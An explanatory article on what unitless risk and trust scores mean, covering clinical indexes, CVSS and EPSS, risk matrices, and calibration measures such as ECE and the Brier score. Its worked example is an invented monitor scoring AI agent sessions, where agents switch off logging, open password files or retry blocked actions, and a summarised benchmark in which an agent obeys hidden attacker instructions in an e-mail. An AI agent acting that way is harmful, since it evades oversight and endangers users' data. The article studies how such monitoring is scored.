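# Calibration and anchoring of unitless risk and trust scores shown to human reviewers

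## Scores, units and reference points

A risk score is a number that a system or a human rater assigns to a case to express its risk, severity, safety or trustworthiness. Hospitals use such scores to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts and child-protection agencies use them to sort cases, and companies that run AI systems use them to decide which outputs a person should look at. Many scores are unitless, meaning nobody has stated what each step represents in probability, money, time or any other quantity. To interpret a unitless score, a reader needs a reference point, which is a stated fact that gives the number meaning, such as how often past cases with that score turned out badly.

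A reviewer who sees only "risk 62 out of 100" lacks most of the information needed to decide whether to act. The screen does not show which outcome the risk refers to, over what period, or in which population. It also does not show whether 62 is rare or ordinary, or how serious a mistake in either direction would be.

Two scores from the same vendor can both run from 0 to 100 and still give the same number different meanings. Epic Systems, an American maker of medical-records software, supplies hospitals with two indexes on which a 62 is high risk on one but can fall below the alert threshold on the other. The End of Life Care Index is used to predict death within one year, and hospitals use it to choose patients for conversations about their future care. A score of 45 or more counts as high risk, according to Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions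 from vendor-supplied versus academic model*. The Deterioration Index is used to predict a sudden worsening during a hospital stay, which means death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or a call to the emergency team. Staff at Stanford Hospital tested it for predicting such events 6 to 18 hours ahead and set the alert at 65, according to Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

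A score's meaning depends on the population as well as the index. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected independent tests of Epic's scores in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. In one study of general admissions, 16% of the patients flagged at a cut-off of 60 on the Deterioration Index had the outcome. In another, of patients with COVID-19, the figure was 74% at a cut-off of 69. The nine-point difference in cut-offs is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The COVID-19 patients were also much sicker as a group, with 26% having the outcome overall, compared with 12% in the other study.

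Gensheimer and colleagues studied 1,399 patients with metastatic cancer. About a quarter scored above 61 on the End of Life Care Index, so a score of 62 was not unusual in that group. Gallo and colleagues studied 9,896 patients on hospital wards, and only 771 of them ever reached 65 on the Deterioration Index.

The harm of a wrong decision is the hardest thing to judge from a score alone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is 10% or more. Let B be the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour and H the harm of the same operation on a benign one. At a probability t, the expected benefit equals the expected harm when t × B = (1 − t) ×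 H, so t = 0.1 gives B = 9H. A surgeon who uses the 10% rule therefore accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to a range from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to three for every two. Because these thresholds were probabilities, the clinicians could see what they disagreed about. A score of "62 out of 100" can't be used in the equation unless the reviewer knows what probability it stands for.

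In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for articles on medical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to define the outcome and its time horizon, describe the target population, specify the model's type of output and explain how they chose any thresholds. These items cover most of the facts missing from a bare score. However, the checklist applies to research articles, and a nurse or analyst usually sees the score on a screen.

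### What kind of number a score is

ISO's *Quantities and units* defines a quantity value as a number together with a reference, as in 5.34 metres. The reference is often a unit, but it can also be a procedure. Rockwell hardness, which engineers use for steel, has no unit, but a reading of 43.5 on the Rockwell C scale has a definite meaning because it refers to a particular test with a particular load. A score without a unit can therefore still be meaningful if it has another kind of reference.

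"Unitless" here has a narrower meaning than "dimensionless". A probability is dimensionless, like a refractive index, but it is not unitless in this narrower sense because it measures a known quantity. An event with a probability of 0.2 is twice as likely as one with a probability of 0.1.

The conclusions a reader can draw from a number depend on the kind of scale it belongs to. The usual classification, from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by the changes one can make to all the numbers without making them less useful.

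| Scale type | Example | Changes that do no damage | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Exchanging any label for another unique label | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | More or less |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Equal differences |
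| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Twice as much" |

Each row allows everything the rows above it allow, and more. Two metres is twice one metre in any unit of length, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Stevens's test for an unfamiliar scale follows from this. If the scale's numbers still serve their purpose after someone squares them all, "it is not even an interval scale".

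Most risk scores fail that test, or at least nobody has shown that they pass it. If a hospital uses a score only to sort a waiting list, squaring every score produces the same list. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration observe in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (2016) that diagnostic software generally produces scores on an arbitrary scale. A patient with a 90 is on average more likely to have the disease than a patient with a 55, but the scores alone do not tell a doctor how likely either one is. This is because many training methods reward the software for separating sick from healthy patients, and the spacing of the scores is a by-product. Converting the scores to a range from 0 to 1 makes them look like probabilities but does not make them match how often patients have the disease.

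A score of 60 need not mean twice the risk of a score of 30. Suppose that in one system 2% of cases with a score of 30 turn out badly and 20% of cases with a score of 60 do, so the risk is ten times as high. In another system the figures are 10% and 11%, so the risk is nearly the same. A reviewer who knows only that a higher score means higher risk cannot tell which system produced the scores.

The End of Life Care Index is a real example of the same problem. According to its documentation, as reported by Gensheimer and colleagues, the score is not a calibrated prediction of mortality, and 25% of people who scored 45 or higher died within a year. If the scores were percentages, at least 45% would have died. Among patients with metastatic cancer the share was 38%, still below 45%. The 25% figure is a useful reference point, but it covers everyone who scored from 45 to 100, so it doesn't give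 the risk for a particular score such as 62.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme as a guide to which statistics an analyst may compute, and complain that its users ignore decades of work on data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averages of ordinal numbers are improper in the strictest sense, but defended them because they often lead to fruitful results. This dispute does not affect the point about risk scores, which concerns what a reader may infer from two numbers on a screen. The 1959 version of Stevens's table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal and puts standard scores under interval scales with a question mark.

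### Ranking cases and stating frequencies

Two different things can be good or bad about a score, and people mix them up constantly.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC (also AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the share of cases with the outcome that are flagged against the share of cases without it that are flagged. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the study by Gensheimer and colleagues, the End of Life Care Index had an AUC of 0.73, so in roughly 27 of 100 such pairs the survivor had the higher score. The vendor had reported 0.86 for cancer patients.

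Calibration is agreement between the probability stated for a group of cases and how often the outcome occurs in that group. If a calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them should have the outcome. Calibration also means the process of converting raw scores into such probabilities using cases whose outcomes are known.

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that have the outcome. The base rate of death within a year was about 1.5% in the population on which Epic developed its index and 23% in the patients with metastatic cancer. People flagged at 45 died at about 17 times the base rate in the first group, but at less than twice the base rate in the second.

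A cut-off is the score at or above which someone flags a case or treats it differently, such as the 45 and the 65 above. It can turn any ordered scale into a yes or a no.

If four invented cases have scores between 0 and 1, squaring every score keeps the cases in the same order, so discrimination stays the same, but calibration can change.

| Case | Outcome occurred | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
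| A | Yes | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| B | No | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | Yes | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| D | No | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Cases A and C had the outcome and B and D did not, so there are four ways to pair a case that had it with one that did not. A scores higher than both B and D, and C scores higher than D but lower than B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Squaring the scores keeps the same three pairs in the right order, so the AUC does not change, but every apparent probability drops. The average falls from 0.5, which matches the two outcomes in four cases, to 0.3. Four cases are far too few to judge calibration, but the arithmetic is the same with four million, because squaring lowers every number strictly between 0 and 1 and never changes which of two is larger.

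In general, any transformation that keeps distinct scores distinct and in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect estimates, proves this by noting that the AUC depends only on which scores exceed which, and such a transformation preserves that. Van Calster and colleagues give a more troubling example. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, but a clinician following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

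When scores are transformed, their cut-offs have to change too. A cut-off of 0.5 flags A and B in the table, but only A once the scores are squared. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 restores the original result. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), on the confidence scores of language models, makes the same observation about any strictly increasing adjustment. Because such adjustments leave AUC unchanged, even a high published AUC gives a reviewer no grounds for reading 0.62 as 62%. Nor can they improve a poor ranking.

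A perfectly calibrated score can have any AUC from 0.5 to 1, so a developer need not give up calibration to improve discrimination. The earlier belief that the two compete rested on a proof by Diamond that a perfectly calibrated model cannot have an AUC above 0.83. Chen and colleagues found that the proof assumes the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, which real probabilities need not be.

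### Two meanings of "anchor"

Writers on scores use the word "anchor" for two unrelated things.

Anchoring a scale means attaching reference points to it so that a given number means the same thing to everyone. School testing has a well-developed way of doing this. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science achievement, reports results on a scale that means little to a parent or a minister. TIMSS's *Scale Anchoring to Interpret Achievement Results* (2024) explains how the study picks four points on the scale (400, 475, 550 and 625) and describes what students at each one know and can do.

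The anchoring effect is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen. Tversky and Kahneman identified it in 1974. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* explains that people start from the number and adjust too little, even when the number is random.

A note that explains what happened to past cases with a score of 62 anchors the scale. A reviewer who sees the 62 on the same screen before reading the file may shift their judgement towards it, with or without the note.

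### The monitoring example

An invented example illustrates all these terms. A company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An automatic monitor scores each of the agent's sessions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious behaviour. Investigators later examine all 10,000 sessions and find that 100 were harmful. A session with a score of 62 is in the fourth band.

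| Score band | Sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 20–39 | 2,000 | 13 |
| 40–59 | 700 | 20 |
| 60–79 | 240 | 30 |
| 80–100 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 |

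## How raw scores are built and what arithmetic they allow

Developers build most scores by adding up points for warning signs, taking a trained model's output between 0 and 1, or combining several weighted indicators into a composite. The monitor that gave a session a 62 could have used any of these methods, and the 62 means something different under each one until someone compares the monitor's scores with outcomes.

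### Adding up points

A points system gives a few points to each finding on a short list, and a person can add them up without a computer. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, trace the idea to a 1928 parole model. Their medical example is CHADS2, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the findings and the points, so a total of 3 meant only "more than 2" until researchers estimated the risk for each total. The risk is 1.9% at 0 points, 5.9% at 3 and 18.2% at 6. The risk at 6 points is about three times the risk at 3, not twice, because each extra point multiplies the risk by nearly 1.5.

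Other developers start from logistic regression, a statistical model in which each finding adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to a total s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into a probability p. Adding 0.60 to s multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^0.60, or about 1.8.

Suppose the company with the AI agent wants a checklist that an analyst can total by hand, separate from its automatic monitor. The company fits a regression to past sessions. In the fitted model, s starts at −5.5 and rises with each of four findings. To get whole numbers, the company divides every coefficient by the smallest one and rounds.

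| Finding | Coefficient | Divided by 0.60 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session lasted over an hour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Agent retried a blocked action | 0.85 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Agent opened a password file | 1.45 | 2.42 | 2 |
| Agent switched off logging | 2.15 | 3.58 | 4 |

Three sessions show what the rounding costs.

| What the agent did | s | Probability of harm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retried a blocked action, opened a password file | −3.20 | 3.9% | 3 |
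| Switched off logging | −3.35 | 3.4% | 4 |
| Ran for over an hour, retried a blocked action, opened a password file | −2.60 | 6.9% | 4 |

The last two sessions tie at 4 points, although the regression's risk estimate for one is twice that for the other. The first session has fewer points than the second but a higher estimated risk. Squaring a score preserves the order of cases, but rounding coefficients can change it, so the checklist loses some discrimination as well as calibration.

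The company might then rescale the checklist to run from 0 to 100, because people are used to that range. The maximum is 8 points, so 4 points become 50. An analyst could easily read 50 out of 100 as an even chance of harm, but the regression estimates 3.4% and 6.9% for the two sessions. A session with all four findings would score 100, but its estimated probability of harm is 39%.

Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding and scaling can damage calibration in ways that are hard to repair. Their method avoids rounding by searching directly among small whole numbers for the set that best fits the data. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, search in a similar way, typically with points between −5 and 5, but for the set that leads to the best decisions at thresholds fixed in advance. Each true case above a threshold t counts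 as a gain of 1, and each false alarm as a loss of t/(1 − t). At t = 0.1 the loss is one-ninth, the same ratio as in the surgeons' 10% rule.

### Taking a model's output

Many models end with the same formula as the regression above, or a similar one, so their outputs fall between 0 and 1 whether or not they are accurate probabilities.

A model's output can be far from the true probability if harmful sessions are more common in its training data than in actual use. Only 1% of sessions in the monitoring example were harmful, but a developer might train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions so that the model has enough harmful ones to learn from. If that model gives a session 0.62, the odds of harm are 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, assuming half of all sessions are harmful. In actual use the starting odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 1.63/99, or 0.0165, which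 is a probability of 1.6%.

Even the 1.6% is right only if the model was accurate on its training mix. Until someone has checked this, a reviewer can use the output for little more than deciding which session to open first.

### Composite trust scores

Most "trust scores" for vendors, software and AI agents are composites. Their designers pick several indicators, score each one, and add up the weighted scores.

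*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software for scoring AI agents, developed under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software reads the record of what an agent did on a task and scores it from 0 to 100 on ten measures, including planning, choice of tools and resistance to attack. The Composite Trust Score is the weighted sum of these ten scores. Tool correctness (whether the tools returned the right answers) has a weight of 0.15, planning 0.10 and security 0.08.

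These weights determine how losses on different components trade off. With a weight of 0.15 for tool correctness and 0.10 for planning, losing 10 points on tool correctness lowers the overall score as much as losing 15 on planning. Nag and colleagues explain the rough order of the weights by noting that some failures spoil every later step, but they add that the weights "remain to be calibrated empirically".

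An average can hide one severe failure behind nine good scores, so the total is capped at 30 if security or either of two other components falls to 29.9 or below. This can make the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with 100 on everything except a security score of 30 gets 92 + 0.08 × 30 = 94.4. If its security score drops by a tenth of a point, its total drops to 30. Instruction integrity, which falls to near 0 when an attacker's prompt has replaced the user's, has no such cap. A score of 0 there and 100 everywhere else gives a total of 85, though in practice other components would probably fall too.

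Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average composite score of 80.6. It scored between 90 and 99 on seven tasks and 30 on the other two, so the average doesn't resemble its score on any task. In one of the two low-scoring tasks, an e-mail contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on that task. The software also labels each run by type of behaviour. It labelled Claude's run "unsafe compliance", meaning the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, and GPT-5's run "safe by incompetence". If those labels are right, the composite score ranked the two runs backwards. Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge model for every run, so the result is weak evidence about the two models. It is better evidence about the composite score, because the software gave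 the same run both a 91 and the label "unsafe compliance".

The component scores can be partly checked against the correct answers in the test environments, but the composite score is not tied to any outcome that could prove it wrong. For example, nobody has stated how often an agent with a composite score of 80 should leak data in a month of use, so no count of leaks could contradict that score.

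*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a similar score for skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The trust score is a weighted sum of four signals, each from 0 to 1: provenance (who signed the package), behaviour (what an automatic analysis of the code found), community (how widely people use it) and history (whether it has had security incidents). If the weights are equal, a skill with a known critical violation can score higher than one in which the analysis has found nothing. A popular, properly signed skill with a clean history and a critical violation gets 0 for behaviour and 1 for the other signals, a total of 0.75. A new skill from an anonymous author, in which the analysis has found nothing, gets 1 for behaviour, 1 for history and 0 for the other two, a total of 0.5. The new skill gets 1 for history partly because nobody has had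 time to find a problem.

Different weights would reverse that order. If the behaviour weight is b and the history weight is h, the totals are 1 − b and b + h, so the new skill comes out ahead once 2b + h exceeds 1. Without an outcome to compare against, no one can show that one choice of b is better than another. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on project management, makes the general point that both the scores and the weights in such methods can be highly subjective.

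There is still a reasonable case for composites. Nag and colleagues point out that ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. A composite also lets buyers apply their own priorities consistently, such as counting signed code twice as much as popularity. The total then reflects those priorities and is not a prediction, although the word "trust" suggests one.

A score built by adding up indicators can still be tested against an outcome. Lockheed Martin's IronMiner, which rates known software flaws from 1 to 10, starts from a weighted sum of 26 indicators. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) explain that the company fitted the weights to a yes-or-no outcome, whether a flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They report that the score correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat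 flaws in the catalogue. Some of these researchers work for Lockheed Martin, and the figure leaves out how many other flaws get equally high scores. But an outsider with the scores and the catalogue could check the figure and count those other flaws.

### Multiplying ranks

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually in about five steps each. Many organisations multiply the two step numbers and call the product the risk. A likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 therefore get the same score, 10, as a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 2.

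Suppose that on a company's scales the first pair stands for a 1% chance of losing $10 million and the second for a 90% chance of losing $10,000. The expected losses are $100,000 and $9,000, so the first is about eleven times the second even though the two risks have the same score.

The steps are ordinal, so the designer could have numbered them differently without changing their order. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, below a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 4, which scores 12. If the designer numbers the top severity step 7 instead of 5, the first risk scores 14 and moves ahead, although neither risk has changed.

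The standard analysis of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox noted that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to a summary by the risk consultant Talbot (2018). People widely assume that a matrix's colours reflect an underlying quantitative ranking, according to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Cox worked out the conditions under which they do.

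The ranking can even be entirely backwards. In a two-by-two grid, probability p and loss c each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If worse hazards are rarer, so that p = 0.75 − c, hazards with c between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low and have an expected loss p × c above 0.125. All the others are rated medium and have an expected loss below 0.125, so every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one. The assumption is plausible because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them rarer.

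Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He defends them because they help keep a workshop discussion on track, and he thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later reply to critics, he mostly agrees with their findings but argues that they studied poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs that people use in practice. His defence is fair for a matrix used in a meeting, where somebody can object that a 1% chance of losing $10 million doesn't belong beside a near-certain loss of $10,000, but it doesn't help a reviewer who later sees only the 10 on a screen. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the ranks with ranges of actual quantities and probability distributions, which would at least preserve the information lost by multiplying ranks.

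### Two scores for one software flaw

Computer security offers a direct comparison between an ordinal severity score and a probability, because thousands of software flaws have both.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now at version 4.0, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a calculator converts the answers into a score. If nobody answers the questions about current threats and the local environment, the calculator assumes the most severe answers, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and those from 9.0 "critical". The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk".

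Most of the research concerns the previous version, 3.1, whose formula is easier to follow. The calculator assigns each answer a decimal value, multiplies four of the values to get exploitability, combines three others to get impact, and adds the two results. For a flaw that stays within one component, the worst possible answers give an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 5.87, and their sum rounds up to 9.8. Every flaw with those answers gets 9.8, whatever else is different about it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, cite earlier critics who objected that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

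The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws and has new estimates daily. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the firm that builds the model, describes a separate calibration step that turns the model's output into usable probabilities. EPSS also gives a percentile, which is the share of other flaws with a lower estimate. GitHub (2024), which shows both numbers in its list of security advisories, gives the example of a flaw with a 90.534% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which puts it at the 95th percentile.

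*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or for an organisation's own defences. EPSS also covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so a company can't multiply the score by its own potential loss without first estimating how likely attackers are to target that company.

A probability permits arithmetic that a CVSS score doesn't, such as conversion from one time period to another. Hellsten and colleagues convert a 30-day probability p into a yearly one with 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). An estimate of 3.5% for 30 days becomes 35% for a year if the estimate stays constant, an assumption they call naive.

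*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) tracks the scores of one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in CVSS 3.1 and EPSS version 4. A week after the flaw was published in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS estimate of 3.5%. After 30 days, the EPSS estimate had risen to 63.8%. The CVSS score used in the paper had fallen to 8.8 because the NVD had by then published its own assessment, which took precedence over another organisation's earlier one. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws in March 2026.

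They then compared the two scores on all flaws published from mid-March to the end of 2025. For each score, they listed the top 5% of flaws 30 days after publication and counted how many of the 40 flaws that entered the catalogue in the next 180 days were on the list. EPSS caught 16 and CVSS caught 5. So many flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, but even the most favorable tie-break would have caught only 9. For early 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but tie-breaking could have put CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5, so that comparison doesn't show which score is better.

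CVSS isn't meant to predict attacks, so these results don't show that it measures severity badly. They do matter for the many people who use it as if it did predict attacks. Of the 196 CVSS users Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 59% used it to decide which flaws to deal with first. Empirical Security, which has an interest in the matter, points out that fixing every flaw scored 7.0 or higher can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws.

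Anyone can check whether EPSS estimates are wrong. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* page shows that the estimate for one flaw rose from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day version 5 replaced version 4. If similar jumps occurred across thousands of flaws, counting the attacks over the next 30 days would show which version was closer. The 23% improvement that Empirical Security reports for version 5 doesn't answer this question, because the firm's measure rewards ranking exploited flaws above harmless ones, which is discrimination rather than calibration.

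### How consistently people assign CVSS scores

A severity score that isn't tied to an outcome could still be useful if everyone assigned it the same way, but Wunder and colleagues found that experienced users often disagreed. Their 196 participants, who had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years, each rated four common weaknesses using version 3.1. One weakness lets an attacker plant code in a web page, where it runs whenever somebody visits. When asked whether this attack needs a user to take part, 58% chose yes, the official answer, and a coefficient of agreement was 0.02, where 1 is perfect. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether damage can spread beyond the flawed component, whichever flaw they were rating. One participant compared asking ten people to "10 coin tosses", and another admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force the score down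 to "low".

Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 ratings, 51 changed, 27 up and 24 down, which looks like noise rather than a change of mind about severity. These figures probably overstate the problem for an average weakness, because the researchers picked cases that experts had called difficult and repeated the less consistent ones. Version 4.0 has also dropped the scope question.

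Records of real flaws also show inconsistent scoring. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared version 3.1 scores up to January 2025 from the NVD and from the organisations, often software vendors, that register flaws. The two sources disagreed on 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61%. Microsoft had 159 groups of flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, and its own assessments differed within 75 of them. Not all of this is error, since a vendor may know that a security feature, on by default in its product, makes the attack harder. The paper also reports improvement since 2025.

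In April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation that registered a flaw had already given one (NIST, 2026). The number of flaws reported each year had more than tripled since 2020, and NIST wanted to avoid duplicate work. Most new flaws scored by their registrar will therefore have no second score for comparison, which will make disagreement harder to see.

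## Calibration: from a score to an observed frequency

A score gets a unit once someone counts the outcomes of past cases with that score. In the monitoring example, a session with a score of 62 falls in the 60–79 band, where investigators found harm in 30 of 240 sessions, or 12.5%. A reviewer who read the 62 as a percentage would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

Formally, let p(x) be the probability a system gives to case x, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The system is perfectly calibrated if P(y = 1 | p(x) = v) = v for every value v that it uses. That is, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases given probability v.

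Calibration lets a person apply a threshold directly. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who relies only on a calibrated forecast can follow that rule, even if a better forecast exists. The surgeons' 10% rule for ovarian tumours also depends on calibration.

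### Measuring the gap

Few systems give many cases the same probability, so analysts sort cases into bins of similar probability. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate that the system overestimates the risk.

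The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k holds n_k of the N cases, with an average forecast f_k and an observed frequency o_k, then ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |o_k − f_k|. Suppose the company with the AI agent reads the rounded midpoint of each score band as a percentage.

| Score band | Forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of sessions | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
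| 0–19 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.700 | 0.069 |
| 20–39 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.059 |
| 40–59 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.471 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| 60–79 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| 80–100 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.177. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the two lowest bands, which analysts would rarely open. The band containing the 62 has the largest gap but contributes only 8% of the total. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band, here 0.575. It suits high-stakes uses better, although a single sparse band can determine it.

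A low ECE is easy to get when the outcome is rare. A monitor that gave every session a probability of 0 would have an ECE of only 0.01 here but would miss all 100 harmful sessions.

The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. Suppose two harmful sessions each have a forecast of 0.501 and two harmless ones each have a forecast of 0.499. With five equal-width bins, all four fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.5, and the ECE is 0. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the harmful sessions from the harmless ones, and the ECE is 0.499.

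Reliability diagrams of real data can be almost as unstable. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows drastically different diagrams for the same 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, when they are grouped into 9, 10 and 11 bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the binned ECE can overestimate the true error and that the best number of bins changes with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of cases generally do better than bins of equal width.

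Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem, because ECE is discontinuous. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that slight changes in the forecasts can change ECE a great deal. In the four-session example, moving every forecast to exactly 0.5 lowers the unbinned ECE from 0.499 to 0, although the forecasts become less useful. Researchers have proposed many replacements. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates the error with a fitted classifier instead of a histogram, and *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes checking calibration over ranges of probabilities. Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a measure, including robustness to tiny changes and a clear meaning for decisions, and find that no existing measure has all four.

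Guo and colleagues observe that a reliability diagram also doesn't show how many cases each point is based on. In the monitoring example, the 50% in the top band comes from only 60 sessions. Its 95% interval, the range of true frequencies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 38% to 62%. The interval for the band containing the score of 62 runs from about 9% to 17%. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a shaded region around the diagonal to show how far the points would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

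### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, B = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)², so lower is better. When many cases share each forecast, it splits exactly into three parts:

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − o_k)², the weighted average of the squared calibration gaps, so despite the name, a larger value means worse calibration. Resolution is Σ (n_k/N) × (o_k − o)², where o is the base rate, and it grows as the groups' observed frequencies differ more from the base rate. Uncertainty is o × (1 − o), which depends only on the base rate.

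The band midpoints give a Brier score of 0.0485 − 0.0018 + 0.0099 = 0.0566. If the company ignored its monitor and gave every session the base rate of 1%, reliability and resolution would both be 0 and the Brier score would be 0.0099. Reading the scores as percentages therefore makes the Brier score almost six times as high as having no monitor, even though the monitor ranks sessions well. If the company replaces each midpoint with the band's observed frequency, the Brier score falls to 0.0081.

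Brier scores are small when the outcome is rare, so a reader needs the base-rate forecast's score for comparison. The drop from 0.0099 to 0.0081 is small in absolute terms, but the monitor behind it put 60 of the 100 harmful sessions into a group of 300, which would save investigators a lot of work.

The Brier score measures overall performance, not calibration alone. People often misread it, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) argues that statements in the literature reinforce the mistakes. An appendix to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration, but the constant 1% forecast is perfectly calibrated on these sessions and scores 0.0099.

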